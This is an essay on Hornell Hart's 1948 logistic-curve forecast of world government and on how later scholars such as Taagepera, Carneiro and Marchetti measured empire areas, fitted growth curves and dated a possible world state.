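# Hornell Hart's logistic curve of political areas as a forecast of world government

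## Hornell Hart and the 1948 forecast

Hornell Hart (1888–1967) was an American sociologist who fitted mathematical curves to historical data to forecast social change. He taught ethics at Hartford Theological Seminary for five years before becoming professor of sociology at Duke University in 1938, and he also wrote on parapsychology. "The Logistic Growth of Political Areas" appeared in the journal *Social Forces* in 1948. It is one of a series of writings in which Hart argued that the areas of history's largest empires had grown along an S-shaped logistic curve, and asked whether mathematics could predict a world government.

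World government means one political authority over all or nearly all of humanity, whether by conquest or federation. Arguably none has existed, as the *World Government* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, although rulers and philosophers have imagined one since ancient times. The historical case for expecting one starts from the growth in the size of polities, or self-governing political units. Egypt, the largest polity of about 2800 BC, covered roughly 0.25 million square kilometres. The British Empire covered 34 million around 1920, according to political scientist Rein Taagepera's *Size and duration of empires* (1978).

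### The writings of 1931 to 1949

Taagepera credits Hart with being the first to suggest that the areas of successive record-breaking "landborne" empires might follow a logistic curve. He traces the suggestion to a page of Hart's book *The Technique of Social Progress* (1931) and to "Logistic Social Trends", a 1945 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Between the two, Hart had his pamphlet *Can World Government Be Predicted by Mathematics?* privately printed in Durham and wrote a 1944 article on whether prehistoric political units had already tended to grow. The pamphlet's date is uncertain. The Online Books Page gives 1944, while the economist Joseph Spengler (1949), in *Theories of Socioeconomic Growth*, gives 1943. The 1948 *Social Forces* article was entirely about political areas. In 1949 Hart published a chapter, "Technology and the Growth of Political Areas", in *Technology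 and International Relations*, edited by the sociologist William Ogburn.

Spengler, who also taught at Duke, surveyed theories of social growth and cited the 1948 article alongside seven of Hart's other writings. He summarized all eight together, listing the area of empires among the many things whose growth Hart found a logistic curve to represent well. He reported one territorial forecast, that the rise of air power would probably greatly enlarge the area under one government, as sea power had done when it replaced land power in the modern period. Neither Spengler nor Taagepera attributes to Hart a date for world government, a maximum area for the fitted curve or a full list of the empires behind it. Their accounts firmly support only the general forecast that political areas would grow again, driven by air transport.

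Hart's choice of data favoured that result. He included only record-breaking empires, each larger than every empire before it, so his series had to rise, as Taagepera points out, "by the very definition" of a record. The series omits the centuries in which large empires broke up and nothing of equal size replaced them. The definition does not determine whether the records climb ever faster, at a steady rate, or ever more slowly toward some limit.

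### The logistic curve and Hart's mechanism

The logistic curve describes growth that starts almost exponentially and slows as it nears a fixed ceiling. The Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst introduced it in 1845, by the account in Lancaster University's *Logistic growth function*. If S is the size of the growing thing, K the ceiling and r a constant growth rate, the curve satisfies

dS/dt = r S (1 − S/K)

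and its solution is

S(t) = K / (1 + A e^(−rt))

where A depends on how far below the ceiling the growth began. The work is done by the factor 1 − S/K. As the Mathematical Association of America explains, this factor is close to 1 while S is much smaller than K, so that early growth looks unconstrained, and it drops toward 0 as S approaches K. Growth is fastest at exactly half the ceiling. The curve comes ever closer to K and never reaches it.

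Spengler sets out Hart's explanation for why so many social changes should follow this equation. Hart started from diffusion, the spread of a practice or an invention through a population. He assumed a maximum number of possible adoptions, with p the share already achieved and q the share still to come, so that p + q = 1. New adoptions come from contacts between those who have the practice and those who lack it, and the number of such contacts at any moment is proportional to p times q. That number is small when p is small, because few people can pass the practice on, and when q is small, because few are left to receive it.

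Spengler works this through with round numbers. Shares of .1, .2, .3, .4 and .5 leave .9, .8, .7, .6 and .5 still to come, and the products are .09, .16, .21, .24 and .25. Beyond the halfway point the same products return in reverse order. Plotted in sequence, the increments form a symmetrical hump, and their running total forms an approximate S. The example is simplified because it raises the share in even steps of a tenth, whereas in a real diffusion each increment adds to the share that produces the next. A process that starts at 10 percent and adds p times q each period passes through 19, 34, 57 and 81 percent and reaches 97 percent after five periods.

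This account suits the spread of schooling or of car ownership, where people who have adopted something influence the remaining possible adopters. It applies less easily to a series of empires. If p is the share of the available land that the largest empire holds and q is the share outside it, the equation makes some sense for a single expanding state, because conquest needs both a base and somewhere left to conquer. But the record-holders were different states in different regions, often centuries apart. The Mongols, for example, did not expand from a base inherited from Persia. For the equation to describe the whole series, something other than territory has to accumulate from one empire to the next, and the obvious candidate is technique in transport, weapons and administration.

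The choice of curve also affects the forecast. Hart compared the logistic with two other S-shaped curves, the cumulative normal curve and the Gompertz curve, and found that the logistic usually fitted best. The Gompertz curve is lopsided, with its fastest growth at about 37 percent of the ceiling. If growth peaked today, a logistic would therefore predict a final size of twice the present one, and a Gompertz curve about 2.7 times. Early data often cannot show which curve is right. Ogburn had described the use of American airlines from 1930 to 1944 with a plain exponential, which has no ceiling, and it fitted well. Hart added the later figures and argued that a logistic described the longer series better.

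### Compound surges and air power

A single logistic curve levels off permanently, and Hart did not think that human power had levelled off. In a passage that Spengler quotes, Hart held that people's ability to achieve their purposes had grown at an accelerating rate through all of history and prehistory, with local stagnations and setbacks. He reconciled this with the logistic curve through the compound curve, in which growth runs through a series of logistic or Gompertz surges, each with a higher rate of increase than the last. A crisis often starts, disrupts or ends a surge, and Hart counted basic inventions, discoveries, wars and major depressions among such crises. He thought, for example, that incomes and wages in Europe and America were moving onto a new, higher curve in the 1930s.

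The forecast about air power applies the same idea to territory. Land power had allowed empires of a certain size, sea power then allowed larger ones, and air power would begin another surge. Taagepera's word "landborne" suggests that Hart fitted the land empires as a separate series, which would be consistent with this scheme, but neither Taagepera nor Spengler describes the fitting.

The largest polity shrank during the first fifty years of air power, contrary to Hart's forecast. On Taagepera's figures, it fell from 34 million square kilometres in 1925 to 22.5 million in 1975, after the colonial empires had broken up. A defender of Hart could answer that the sea-borne empires also took a long time to grow, since Spain reached its greatest extent only around 1800 and Britain around 1920. That is a fair reply, but it makes the forecast very hard to test. Ogburn had given a reason for doubt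 as early as 1946, in a study of the social effects of aviation funded by United Airlines. He expected civil aviation to strengthen nationalism in large, loosely knit countries by binding them together, and to encourage internationalism mainly in small countries that were already cohesive. But he too thought that aviation would eventually lead to cooperation in world government, through regional groupings of states.

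### World government after the atomic bomb

Hart published the 1948 article when many people were discussing world government as a practical proposal. During and after the Second World War, campaigners in the United States and the allied countries urged governments to set up a federal world government that could abolish war, rather than just revive the failed League of Nations. *The Politics of World Federation* covers the history of this movement. Emery Reves's best-seller *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), published before the bombing of Hiroshima, argued that industry had outgrown the nation-state and that only federation would resolve the conflict. Forecasts were also circulating, such as the American political scientist Pitman Potter's 1929 prediction that another seventy years would bring complete unification of the world's markets and information, and "something approaching a real world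 state".

Much of this writing relied on cultural lag, Ogburn's term for the delay between a technical change and the adjustment of institutions to it. According to *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag*, a history of internationalist thought on science and machines, Hart produced the most fully articulated version of the lag argument as applied to the atomic bomb. He argued that weapons were improving at an accelerating rate, while the social sciences, which ought to have shown how to direct international cooperation, had fallen behind physics. He hoped they could catch up, and pointed to problems he believed social science had already helped to reduce, including lynching, deaths from typhoid and tuberculosis, and railway accidents. He also plotted the growth of several bodies of knowledge as they became more scientific, to show that the gap could in theory close. Hart therefore held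 two views of world order at once, since his logistic curve described a long growth of political areas while his lag argument called for deliberate action against a danger that had already arrived.

Hart's 1949 chapter began as a paper for a meeting on technology and international relations at the University of Chicago in May 1948. Ogburn, summing up the papers, concluded that inventions in war and transport both tended to amalgamate nations. A durable world state seemed remote to him, but he thought the forces behind very large durable states were already present. Two of the political scientists there, Bernard Brodie and William Fox, did not see political integration as an outcome of the atomic bomb or as a response to it. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, had made a related objection in 1946. He observed that within countries, modern communications had strengthened existing political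 units without creating new ones, so a world joined by technology could stay politically divided. Hart's extension of the curve beyond its data depended on better transport continuing to produce larger governments, but by Morgenthau's argument it might simply make the present ones more secure.

### Spengler's objections and Hart's evidence

In his critique, Spengler distinguished empirical curves, which fit the observations, from rational curves, which also agree with what is known about the process that produced them. Only a rational curve gives good grounds for expecting the pattern to continue. Spengler classed the logistic as empirical. It might describe growth closely, but nobody had shown what social mechanism linked one step of the growth to the next, and he thought it poorly suited to predictions far beyond the present. Hart had hypothesized that contacts between p and q were this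 mechanism, but Spengler asked for evidence of the links themselves.

Spengler also objected that a logistic curve cannot forecast decline, because it rises toward its ceiling and stays there, whereas empires shrink and collapse. Nor can a single logistic curve predict a shift to a higher curve. Hart had proposed compound surges to fix this second defect, and Spengler allowed that they partly did. But a logistic forecast depends on growth slowing predictably. If a new invention can start a faster surge at any time, the slowing of the present curve is little guide to the distant future. Each new surge has its own ceiling, rate and starting date, none of which can be determined from the earlier data. Spengler concluded that the compound hypothesis offered no satisfactory basis for long-run prediction.

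He also objected that the larger a growing unit is relative to its environment, the more likely limits are to slow its growth and prevent a new surge. This criticism applies especially to territory. The British Empire at its peak held about a quarter of the Earth's land outside Antarctica, so no later empire could be much more than four times as large, whatever its means of transport.

In his favor, however, Hart had assembled more than 100 series that closely matched a logistic curve, including human and animal populations, farm and factory output, patents, life expectancy, speed records, the spread of state laws and the distances at which people could kill one another. He concluded that such a close match across such different subjects was probably no accident and expressed "some law of nature" that the study of diffusion might uncover.

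The collection is good evidence that S-shaped growth is common, but much weaker evidence for the forecast about political areas. Spengler describes it as a set of instances in which the curve fitted, and does not say how many series Hart tried without success. A close fit to past data is also a weak test of a prediction. Using the American censuses of 1790 to 1840, Verhulst predicted the population of 1940 to within 1 percent, according to Lancaster University. The same curve failed for the years after 1940, probably because of the Second World War.

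Elsewhere in the same survey, Spengler briefly describes the kind of mechanism he found missing in Hart. Societies with different rules may come to need common ones as they deal with one another, and alliance or conquest then widens the area under a single set of rules. He suggested that in the modern world this could continue until one set covered the globe. His argument does not require the growth to be logistic, and it does not predict when the process would be complete.

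## How to measure the areas and fit the curve

Testing Hart's forecast requires deciding what counts as one polity, which areas to plot and what curve to fit to them. Taagepera rebuilt the data from historical atlases in 1978 and explained his decisions, so his paper shows how far the result depends on each.

### What counts as one polity

Taagepera defined an empire as any large sovereign political entity whose components are not sovereign, whatever its official title. He defined its size as the area of dry land it controlled. He measured most areas with a planimeter, an instrument that gives the area of a region when the user traces its outline on a map. For many ancient empires, he first had to draw the map from accounts of conquests and losses. He plotted more than 100 polities and tabulated the three largest at 84 dates between 3000 BC and AD 1975.

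Borders were often unclear, so he set rules. A tributary counts as part of the empire from the first year of unbroken tribute, even if the empire never absorbed it. A province that gradually breaks away stops counting as soon as its growing autonomy is noticeable. Spheres of influence beyond the official border do not count, and where a border is indistinct in desert or forest, he followed the consensus of the atlases. Feudal kingdoms were the hardest cases. Under the early Capetian kings of France, for example, dukes made their own conquests, as the Normans did in England. In doubtful feudal cases, he favored the larger or more durable unit.

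Such rules can change a record. *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera 1997) lists the Mongol Empire at 24 million square kilometres in 1309 because it treats the empire as formally united until that year. But the Golden Horde, the empire's western part, had been autonomous since 1260. Someone who counted the khanates separately would enter about 11 million for 1300 instead of 24 million, using the area of Yuan China, the largest successor state. Legal form reduced the Soviet Union's area, because Taagepera left out Mongolia and the communist states of Eastern Europe, which were formally independent. However, he included the Indian principalities in the British Empire.

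In the same 1997 paper he proposed a simpler working definition of polities as the coloured patches in historical atlases. This limited his freedom to adjust the data to suit his model, but any error the atlases share will also be in the series.

Taagepera expected an error of about 10 percent, which is optimistic for the early empires. His companion paper, *Size and Duration of Empires: Growth-Decline Curves, 3000 to 600 B.C.* (1978), gives Egypt's area in 1450 BC as 1.0 million square kilometres, plus or minus 0.3 million. The upper figure of 1.3 million includes large areas of desert and land that Egypt held for only a single campaign.

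Later scholarship has changed some entries much more. The 1978 table lists a Median empire, centred in Iran, at 3 million square kilometres in 600 BC. In *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (Book and Sword, 2020), the historian Sean Manning explains that specialists began to doubt this empire in the 1980s. Archaeologists have found no monumental buildings, standardized storehouses or objects with a king's name from it. Manning also added up the areas of the modern countries that once belonged to the Persian Empire and got 6.9 million square kilometres, compared with 5.5 million in the table. In a follow-up, *A Correction on Lists of Empires* (2020), he counted at least eleven empires whose areas other researchers had proposed changing substantially, most by around 50 percent.

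A new study could start from the better maps in *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025), which gives digital borders for more than 1,600 polities from 3400 BC to AD 2024. These borders show only one version of the territory, according to the Seshat history databank, which hosts them.

### Which areas to plot

Hart's series of record-breaking empires had to rise by definition, so its rise alone proves nothing. The number of records might seem more informative. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) gives the number expected by chance. If the draws are independent and come from a distribution that never changes, the kth draw has a 1/k chance of being the largest so far. Adding these chances over n draws gives about ln n + 0.58 expected records, or about 5 for 84 draws. The largest polities at Taagepera's 84 dates include 18 records.

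Even the count of records is weak evidence of a trend, because the dates are not independent. An empire that is large at one date is often still large fifty years later. If each value equals the previous one plus a random step, as likely to go down as up, 84 dates produce about 10 records on average, and they produce 18 or more about one time in six.

The largest-polity series, which follows whichever polity was largest at each date, is a better test of growth than any list of records because it can fall. In 1200 the largest polity was the Jurchen state in northern China, with 2.3 million square kilometres, less than half the size of Persia seventeen centuries earlier. But the low points have risen. Before 700 BC the largest polity's area repeatedly fell below 0.5 million square kilometres, and since 500 BC it has never been less than 2.3 million.

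Taagepera also added together the areas of the three largest polities. This total fluctuates less than the area of the largest polity alone, because one large empire often grows by taking land from another. But it doesn't measure progress toward a single government, because three polities could divide all the land on Earth between them and remain rivals.

### Peaks, curves and the ceiling

Even the combined series swings widely, so Taagepera had to choose between fitting its average and fitting its peaks. He drew an envelope curve, which runs through the peaks. He reasoned that a peak may show the most territory that the political organization of the time could hold together, while a trough shows only a more or less random level below that limit. This is plausible, but fitting the peaks gives a lot of weight to short-lived empires such as the Mongol Empire, which fell apart within a century.

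He first tried an exponential curve. On a graph with a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, exponential growth is a straight line. A line through the peaks from 3000 BC to AD 100 ran much too high for the later empires, and by 2200 it would pass 100 percent of the world's dry land. He therefore fitted a logistic curve to the peaks of the three largest polities, with a ceiling of 133 million square kilometres, which is all the dry land outside Antarctica:

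S = 133 / (1 + 10e^(−0.0012t))

Here S is the combined area in millions of square kilometres and t is the year AD, with years BC as negative numbers.

The equation fits well at some dates. For AD 1 it gives 12.1 million square kilometers, and Han China, Rome and Parthia together held 12.5 million. For 1900 it gives 65.7 million, and Britain, Russia and France held 66 million. The fit is much worse at other dates. In 1300, with the Mongols near their peak, the three largest polities held 26.5 million, while the equation gives 43 million. By 1975 the total had fallen to 42 million, almost 40 percent below the 69 million that Taagepera's equation gives, though he thought decolonization had not brought it much below the envelope. He called the logistic fit only "somewhat better" than the exponential one.

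The curve reaches half the ceiling in 1919, about when the European empires were at their largest, and slows after that. The three largest polities would hold only 79 percent of the land in AD 3000 by the equation, or 75 percent according to Hart's text.

Taagepera later returned to exponential curves in *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok 2024), which describes the growth of the largest empire over 5,000 years as exponential. The choice of curve matters for a forecast because an exponential curve reaches 100 percent of the land on a definite date, whereas a logistic curve with that ceiling never does.

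### Growth in three steps

Taagepera also offered a different reading of the same graph, in which the largest polities jumped in size around 2850 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600 and otherwise grew little.

He attributed the jump of 2850 BC to cities and the division of labour that came with them. Before then, no polity seems to have been larger than 0.1 million square kilometres. Cities gave rulers a centre to govern from, but rulers had not yet found a way to delegate power and take it back. Governors without close supervision tended to become independent princes. No polity before 700 BC covered more than about 1.3 million square kilometres, which is a radius of about 650 kilometres if it was roughly circular. A messenger on horseback, without relays, covered at most 100 kilometres a day, so central control faded about a week's travel from the capital.

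In his account, the Medes and Persians learned to delegate around 600 BC. They ruled through a hierarchy of offices instead of purely personal ties, with satraps governing the provinces. An empire of 5 million square kilometres has a radius of about 1,300 kilometres. Relay stations explain part of the increase because they sped up messages, but he thought the Persians must also have been able to control places that took more days to reach. China later divided provincial authority among three officials who watched one another. If the Median empire was much smaller than the atlases showed, the increase still occurred, but it started some decades later with the Persians and was even more abrupt.

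Taagepera attributed the third step, the jump of AD 1600, to European technology improving so fast that Europeans could conquer people faster than those people could catch up. Earlier conquests had usually been slow enough for the conquered to learn the conquerors' techniques. Europe's advantage was temporary, and most of the colonial empires broke up as the technology spread. Even so, the telegraph, radio and aircraft may keep the largest states from shrinking to their former sizes. Taagepera was not certain that the third step was real, because it might just continue the growth that began around 600 BC.

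In their 2024 book, *More People, Fewer States*, Taagepera and Nemčok now link all three steps to faster messages and call the resulting polities Runner, Rider and Engineer Empires. They move the start of the Engineer Empires from 1600 to 1800, when steamships and the telegraph began to remove the limits set by horses and sails. Three steps are too few to show whether bureaucracy or message speed mattered more.

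The steps and the smooth curve can both describe the areas correctly. Taagepera compared them to records of human speed, where horses, steam engines, cars, aircraft and rockets each produced an S-shaped curve under one larger envelope curve. Hart's compound surges rest on the same idea, and Spengler's objection to those surges also applies to the steps. The past areas can't be used to predict when the next step will come.

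### A worked fit

A small example shows how much an extrapolation depends on the data that go into it. With a ceiling of 133, the logistic equation can be rearranged as

ln(S / (133 − S)) = rt − ln A

so that a logistic curve becomes a straight line with slope r. The left-hand side is 0 when a polity holds half the land and 2.197 when it holds 90 percent. Four areas from Taagepera's table give these values:

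| Polity | Year | Area S (million km²) | ln(S / (133 − S)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 2500 BC | 0.4 | −5.804 |
| Persia | 500 BC | 5.5 | −3.143 |
| Mongol Empire | AD 1300 | 24 | −1.513 |
| British Empire | AD 1925 | 34 | −1.069 |

A line from Egypt to Britain rises by 4.735 in 4,425 years, or 0.00107 a year. At that rate it takes another 999 years to climb from −1.069 to 0, so a single polity would hold half the land in about 2920. Lines from Persia and from the Mongols to Britain are less steep and give later dates:

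| Line to Britain from | Slope per year | Half the land | 90 percent of the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.00107 | about 2920 | about 4980 |
| Persia | 0.00086 | about 3170 | about 5740 |
| Mongol Empire | 0.00071 | about 3430 | about 6520 |

These dates show how sensitive the result is to the data points chosen, and are not forecasts. Starting with the Mongols instead of Egypt delays the 90 percent date by more than 1,500 years. Using the Book and Sword figure of 6.9 million square kilometres for Persia moves the 90 percent date on the Persian line from about 5740 to about 6240. The end point matters even more, since a line from the Mongols to the Soviet Union, which had 22.5 million square kilometres in 1975, slopes downward and never reaches half the land.

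The slope falls with each later starting point, which suggests a ceiling below 133 million square kilometres. If the largest polities had followed a logistic curve with that ceiling, all four points would lie on one line. The line from the Egyptian point to the British one implies 3.3 million square kilometres for Persia and 19.9 million for the Mongols, well below the table's 5.5 million and 24 million. A logistic curve through the same two points with a ceiling of 50 million gives 4.6 million and 24.6 million, which is much closer. That curve never gives any polity more than 38 percent of the land, so it never reaches world government.

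Four points cannot establish that the limit is 50 million. According to the handbook *Forecasting* (2020), fitted logistic curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, so they are often biased toward a low ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about where growth will stop. The paper constructs S-shaped curves that are identical at first and then level off at very different heights, so even perfect early measurements could not tell them apart. The largest polity in history held about 26 percent of the land, so if the ceiling is all the land, every observation comes from the early part of the curve.

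One way around this is to take the ceiling from outside the data, as Taagepera did. Sandberg and colleagues accept this where there is independent reason to expect growth to continue to a known limit. But they also point out that growth can stop before it reaches the maximum possible. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, for example, but it may stop well short of that number once enough people are immune. Similarly, the fact that a polity can't govern more land than exists does not show that any polity will come to govern nearly all of it.

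Setting the ceiling at 133 million square kilometres assumes the outcome that the curve is supposed to predict, because any rising logistic curve with that ceiling approaches 100 percent of the land. The measured areas determine only how fast it does so.

The figure of 133 million is also too high for most of the past, since Persia, for example, had no way to reach the Americas. Taagepera kept a single total for all 5,000 years because changing it raised more problems than it solved. He argued that a seriously wrong total would produce a poor fit. He left out Antarctica because it was the only continent that had stayed uninhabited and that states had not divided among themselves in the usual way.

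### What area leaves out

Taagepera studied area because he could measure it. He described estimates of the populations of past empires as "largely guessing" and estimates of their power as "pure guessing". He argued that area reflects power to some extent, because a large but powerless empire would not stay large for long.

A state's area is only loosely connected to its population, wealth or military strength. Around AD 800, the Islamic Caliphate had more than twice as much land as Tang China but fewer people, about 34 million compared with about 50 million. Canada is the second-largest country by area today but is not second in wealth or military strength, as Taagepera noted in 1997.

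For a forecast of world government, people matter at least as much as land, and the trend toward concentration in large states is much weaker for people. Taagepera estimated that the territory of present-day China held 37 percent of humanity in 1800, a larger share than any empire has held of the world's land. He found essentially no trend since about AD 100 in the concentration of the world's people in large polities. In *More People, Fewer States*, he and Nemčok add that the most populous state's shares of both land and people have fallen since 1800.

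His most serious objection to extending the trend is that large jumps in area often came from nominal control over places where few people lived. Sargon of Akkad gained the desert between Mesopotamia and Syria, the Mongols gained steppe, and Russia gained polar regions that added little to its power. Canada and Australia, much of them tundra and desert, made up about half of the British Empire at its peak, and without them it would not have broken the Mongol record.

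States have now divided up almost all such land, and Antarctica is the only large unclaimed region left on Earth. Any new record therefore has to come "from someone else's hide", as Taagepera put it, through conquest or a more or less voluntary union. Both are much harder than claiming a desert, but fitting a curve to the past areas means treating every square kilometre as equally easy to gain.

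## How to get a date from the trend, and why the published dates differ

Published dates for a world government run from the present century to after AD 5000, although the forecasters worked from much the same history. In a 1967 study, the anthropologist Raoul Naroll estimated an even chance of one by 2200. Louis Marano extended the growth of the largest empire in 1973 and projected that it would cover all the land by 3500. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro predicted a single world state in about 2300 in a 1978 chapter. Taagepera compared these three dates in 1997 and added his own, about 4000. Marchetti and Ausubel, in *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires* (2012), suggested that a global empire might take only "a couple more generations". Taagepera and Nemčok gave the most recent estimate, about 4600, in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024).

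| Forecast | Quantity | Curve or main assumption | Date | What the date means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naroll 1967 | Sizes of past empires | Largest state never smaller than the Soviet Union | 2200 | 50 percent chance of a world state |
| Marano 1973 | Area of the largest empire | Exponential | 3500 | One empire fills the land |
| Carneiro 1978 | Number of self-governing polities | Trend of the last 2,000 years | about 2300 | Most probable date for one polity |
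| Taagepera 1978 | Area of the three largest polities | Logistic | 3000 | Three states hold 75 percent of the land |
| Taagepera 1997 | Effective number of polities | Exponential | 3800 by area, 4300 by population, about 4000 jointly | 50 percent chance of one polity |
| Marchetti and Ausubel 2012 | Travel time from the capital | Limit of 14 days | a couple of generations | A global empire appears |
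| Taagepera and Nemčok 2024 | Largest state's share | Exponential | 4400 by area, 5300 by population, about 5000 combined | Trend reaches one state |
| Taagepera and Nemčok 2024 | Effective number of polities | Exponential | 3700 by area, 5000 by population | Trend reaches one state |

Some of the dates describe different events. Three states holding 75 percent of the land in the year 3000 could still be at war with one another. Carneiro's endpoint is much stricter, because a single surviving microstate would keep the count of states above one.

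### Carneiro's count of polities

Carneiro counted every self-governing unit as one, whether it was a village or an empire. According to Taagepera's summary of the 1978 chapter, Carneiro estimated fewer than 200,000 units around 9000 BC and a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro placed the peak at about half a million around 1500 BC and the current number at 193. The early figures are necessarily rough. Taagepera made his own estimate for about 3200 BC by assuming that each small group controlled about 100 square kilometres, which gives 1.3 million groups of about ten people.

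The number first rose because villages split once they reached a certain size. Splitting continued after the peak, but by then larger polities were absorbing villages faster than new ones formed.

Carneiro's explanation for this absorption began with fieldwork in central Brazil in 1953. The Kuikuru lived in one independent village of about 145 people, yet their manioc farming produced more per unit of land or labour than the farming of the Inca, whose empire had about ten million people. A food surplus therefore could not be enough to create a state. Both regions had wars, but a defeated village in Amazonia could move away and farm just as well somewhere else. The valleys of coastal Peru were enclosed by desert, mountains and sea, so once they were full, the losers had to stay and submit. Carneiro called this confinement circumscription. Victorious villages became chiefdoms, and chiefdoms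 conquered one another until some valleys had a single kingdom. He also found circumscription in the valleys of the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus, and added that crowded neighbours could block escape too, though more slowly.

The sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn (1990), in *World State Formation*, reports that Carneiro explained the whole trend by a "principle of competitive exclusion". In ecology, this principle holds that two species that depend on the same limited resource cannot coexist indefinitely. Among polities, the stronger absorb the weaker until only one is left. Circumscription makes the argument more plausible today, because states have divided almost all the land and a defeated population has nowhere to go.

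Carneiro concluded from the trend of the last 2,000 years that a world state would almost certainly form within the next millennium, most probably around 2300. If the count fell at a constant percentage rate from its peak of 600,000 in 1000 BC to 193 in 2005, it would reach 1 only around 3970. To reach 1 by 2300, it would have to fall almost seven times as fast as it has on average since the peak. The earlier date therefore depends on assuming that a recent, steeper rate of decline will last. By 2005 Carneiro still called the trend irresistible, but he was much less specific about the date, saying in an interview that a world state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

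History offers some support for competitive exclusion. Chase-Dunn cites David Wilkinson, who counted about 23 cases in which one empire conquered every significant rival within its own system of interacting states. But these empires lasted only about 200 years on average, while the systems of several competing states that Wilkinson could date lasted about 380. Unlike an extinct species, a conquered polity often returns. In an example from Carneiro's own lecture, the chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, had the common weakness of leaving conquered chiefs in office, and around 1560 one of them stopped paying tribute and broke away. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, avoided this by replacing local chiefs with his brothers, half-brothers and sons.

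Other researchers doubt that conquest was the general mechanism. Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, object that Carneiro implicitly assumed that every community wanted to conquer its neighbours. According to Widdowson, in *Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution*, they found that plunder was common among village societies but conquest was almost absent. The anthropologist Robert Graber had proposed a version that avoids this problem by making no claim about how societies merge. In Widdowson's account of it, growing societies split while there is empty land and merge once there is none, and the number of societies then falls in proportion as population density rises.

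Neither version fits the twentieth century well. The world's population almost quadrupled, so Graber's rule would have cut the number of states to about a quarter, but the number rose. Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over*, acknowledged that population pressure and much war had brought only a modest increase in the average population of nations. Perhaps pressure and war are necessary for larger polities but not sufficient, or perhaps integration now happens through voluntary federation, with the League of Nations and the United Nations as early steps. He found a strong correlation between federation and population density (R² = .75), but this is weak evidence because it comes from eleven observations ten years apart, and any two things that rise through a century tend to correlate. The United Nations is also far from being a federal state. Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2010), in *Accelerating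 Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, point out that its members can legitimately go to war and remain members, while the provinces of a federal state may not fight one another.

### The effective number of polities

A simple count gives Monaco the same weight as China. Taagepera's 1997 model used the effective number of polities instead, which weights each polity by its size:

N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

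A is the total area, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of the individual polities. Suppose four polities hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the land. The squares of these shares add up to 3,332, and 10,000 divided by 3,332 is 3.0, so land is as concentrated as it would be among three equal polities. Shares of 53, 17, 9, 9, 8, 3 and 1 percent also give 3.0, so the number does not show whether one polity has a majority.

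Its great advantage for ancient history is that small polities hardly affect it, so historians can estimate it without knowing how many villages there were in 500 BC. If only the shares of 53 and 17 percent were known in that last example, the result would still lie between 2.82 and 3.23.

Taagepera assumed that the effective number falls by a constant percentage each year, because he had no theoretical reason to expect the rate to rise or fall. With t as the year AD, his best fits were

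by area: N = 1300e^(−0.0019t)

by population: N = 31e^(−0.0008t)

A single world polity corresponds to N = 1. Setting the area equation equal to 1 gives

t = ln 1300 / 0.0019 = 7.170 / 0.0019 ≈ 3770

which he rounded to 3800. The population equation gives 3.434 / 0.0008, or about 4290, which he rounded to 4300.

These two dates ought to be the same, since a state with all the land would also have all the people. Taagepera reasoned that large polities tend to include the most densely inhabited places, so the effective number by population should lie between 1 and the number by area. Without further information, he took the geometric mean of these limits, which makes the population number the square root of the area number, so that both reach 1 together. The fitted lines come close to this rule but cross at about 2 instead of 1. With slightly different coefficients, 1300e^(−0.0018t) and 36e^(−0.0009t),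 they obey it exactly and both reach 1 in 3982, which gives his joint date of about 4000.

The area line accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the data (r² = .90) and the population line for 68 percent. The area figure is less impressive than it looks, because the effective number fell from perhaps a million to 24 over 5,000 years, and almost any steadily falling curve would capture most of such a large drop. The scatter around the line is a more useful measure of uncertainty. All the values lie within a factor of 10 of the line, which is equivalent to about 1,200 years at the fitted rate. The lower edge of this band reaches 1 around 2600 and the upper edge around 5000. Taagepera concluded that a world state was highly unlikely before about 2600, even briefly, and had an even chance by 3800. A world of two equal states could appear briefly by 2200 but would not have an even chance until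 3400.

The population date is much less reliable. The effective number by population had fallen to about 5 around AD 100, when the fitted line gives 29, and it was 15 in 1995, when the line gives 6. The data show no lasting decline over those nineteen centuries, so the date of 4300 comes mainly from the data from before AD 100. The date is also very sensitive to the slope. A slope of 0.0008 could be rounded from anything between 0.00075 and 0.00085, and those two values give dates of about 4580 and 4040.

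The 2024 estimates are similar in kind. Taagepera and Nemčok extended the trend in the largest state's share of the world's land to 100 percent and got the year 4400. The most populous state's share of the world's people gave 5300, and their effective numbers gave 3700 and 5000. The average of the four dates is 4600. The political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, reviewing the book, quotes the year as 4616, which is far more precise than four estimates spread over 1,600 years can justify. The four estimates are not independent either, because the largest states also dominate the effective numbers.

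Taagepera and Nemčok also propose a square-root law: the most populous state's share of the world's people tends to be the square root of its share of the land. China, with about 7 percent of the land, should have about 27 percent of the people, and in 1995 it had 21 percent. Under this law both shares must reach 100 percent together, yet the separate fits put the dates 900 years apart. Their firmest conclusion is that a single world state is highly unlikely much before 3000. The average date, 4600, assumes that humanity survives until then, and Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) warn that damage to the biosphere could end human existence first.

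### Fourteen days from the capital

Cesare Marchetti, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, and Jesse Ausubel, of Rockefeller University, reached a much earlier date because they looked for the limit that had stopped past empires from growing instead of extending the historical trend in area. In twenty cases, from ancient Persia to the European Union, they found that an empire's border lay at most about 14 days from its capital by the fastest transport available, so a messenger could go out and return within a lunar month.

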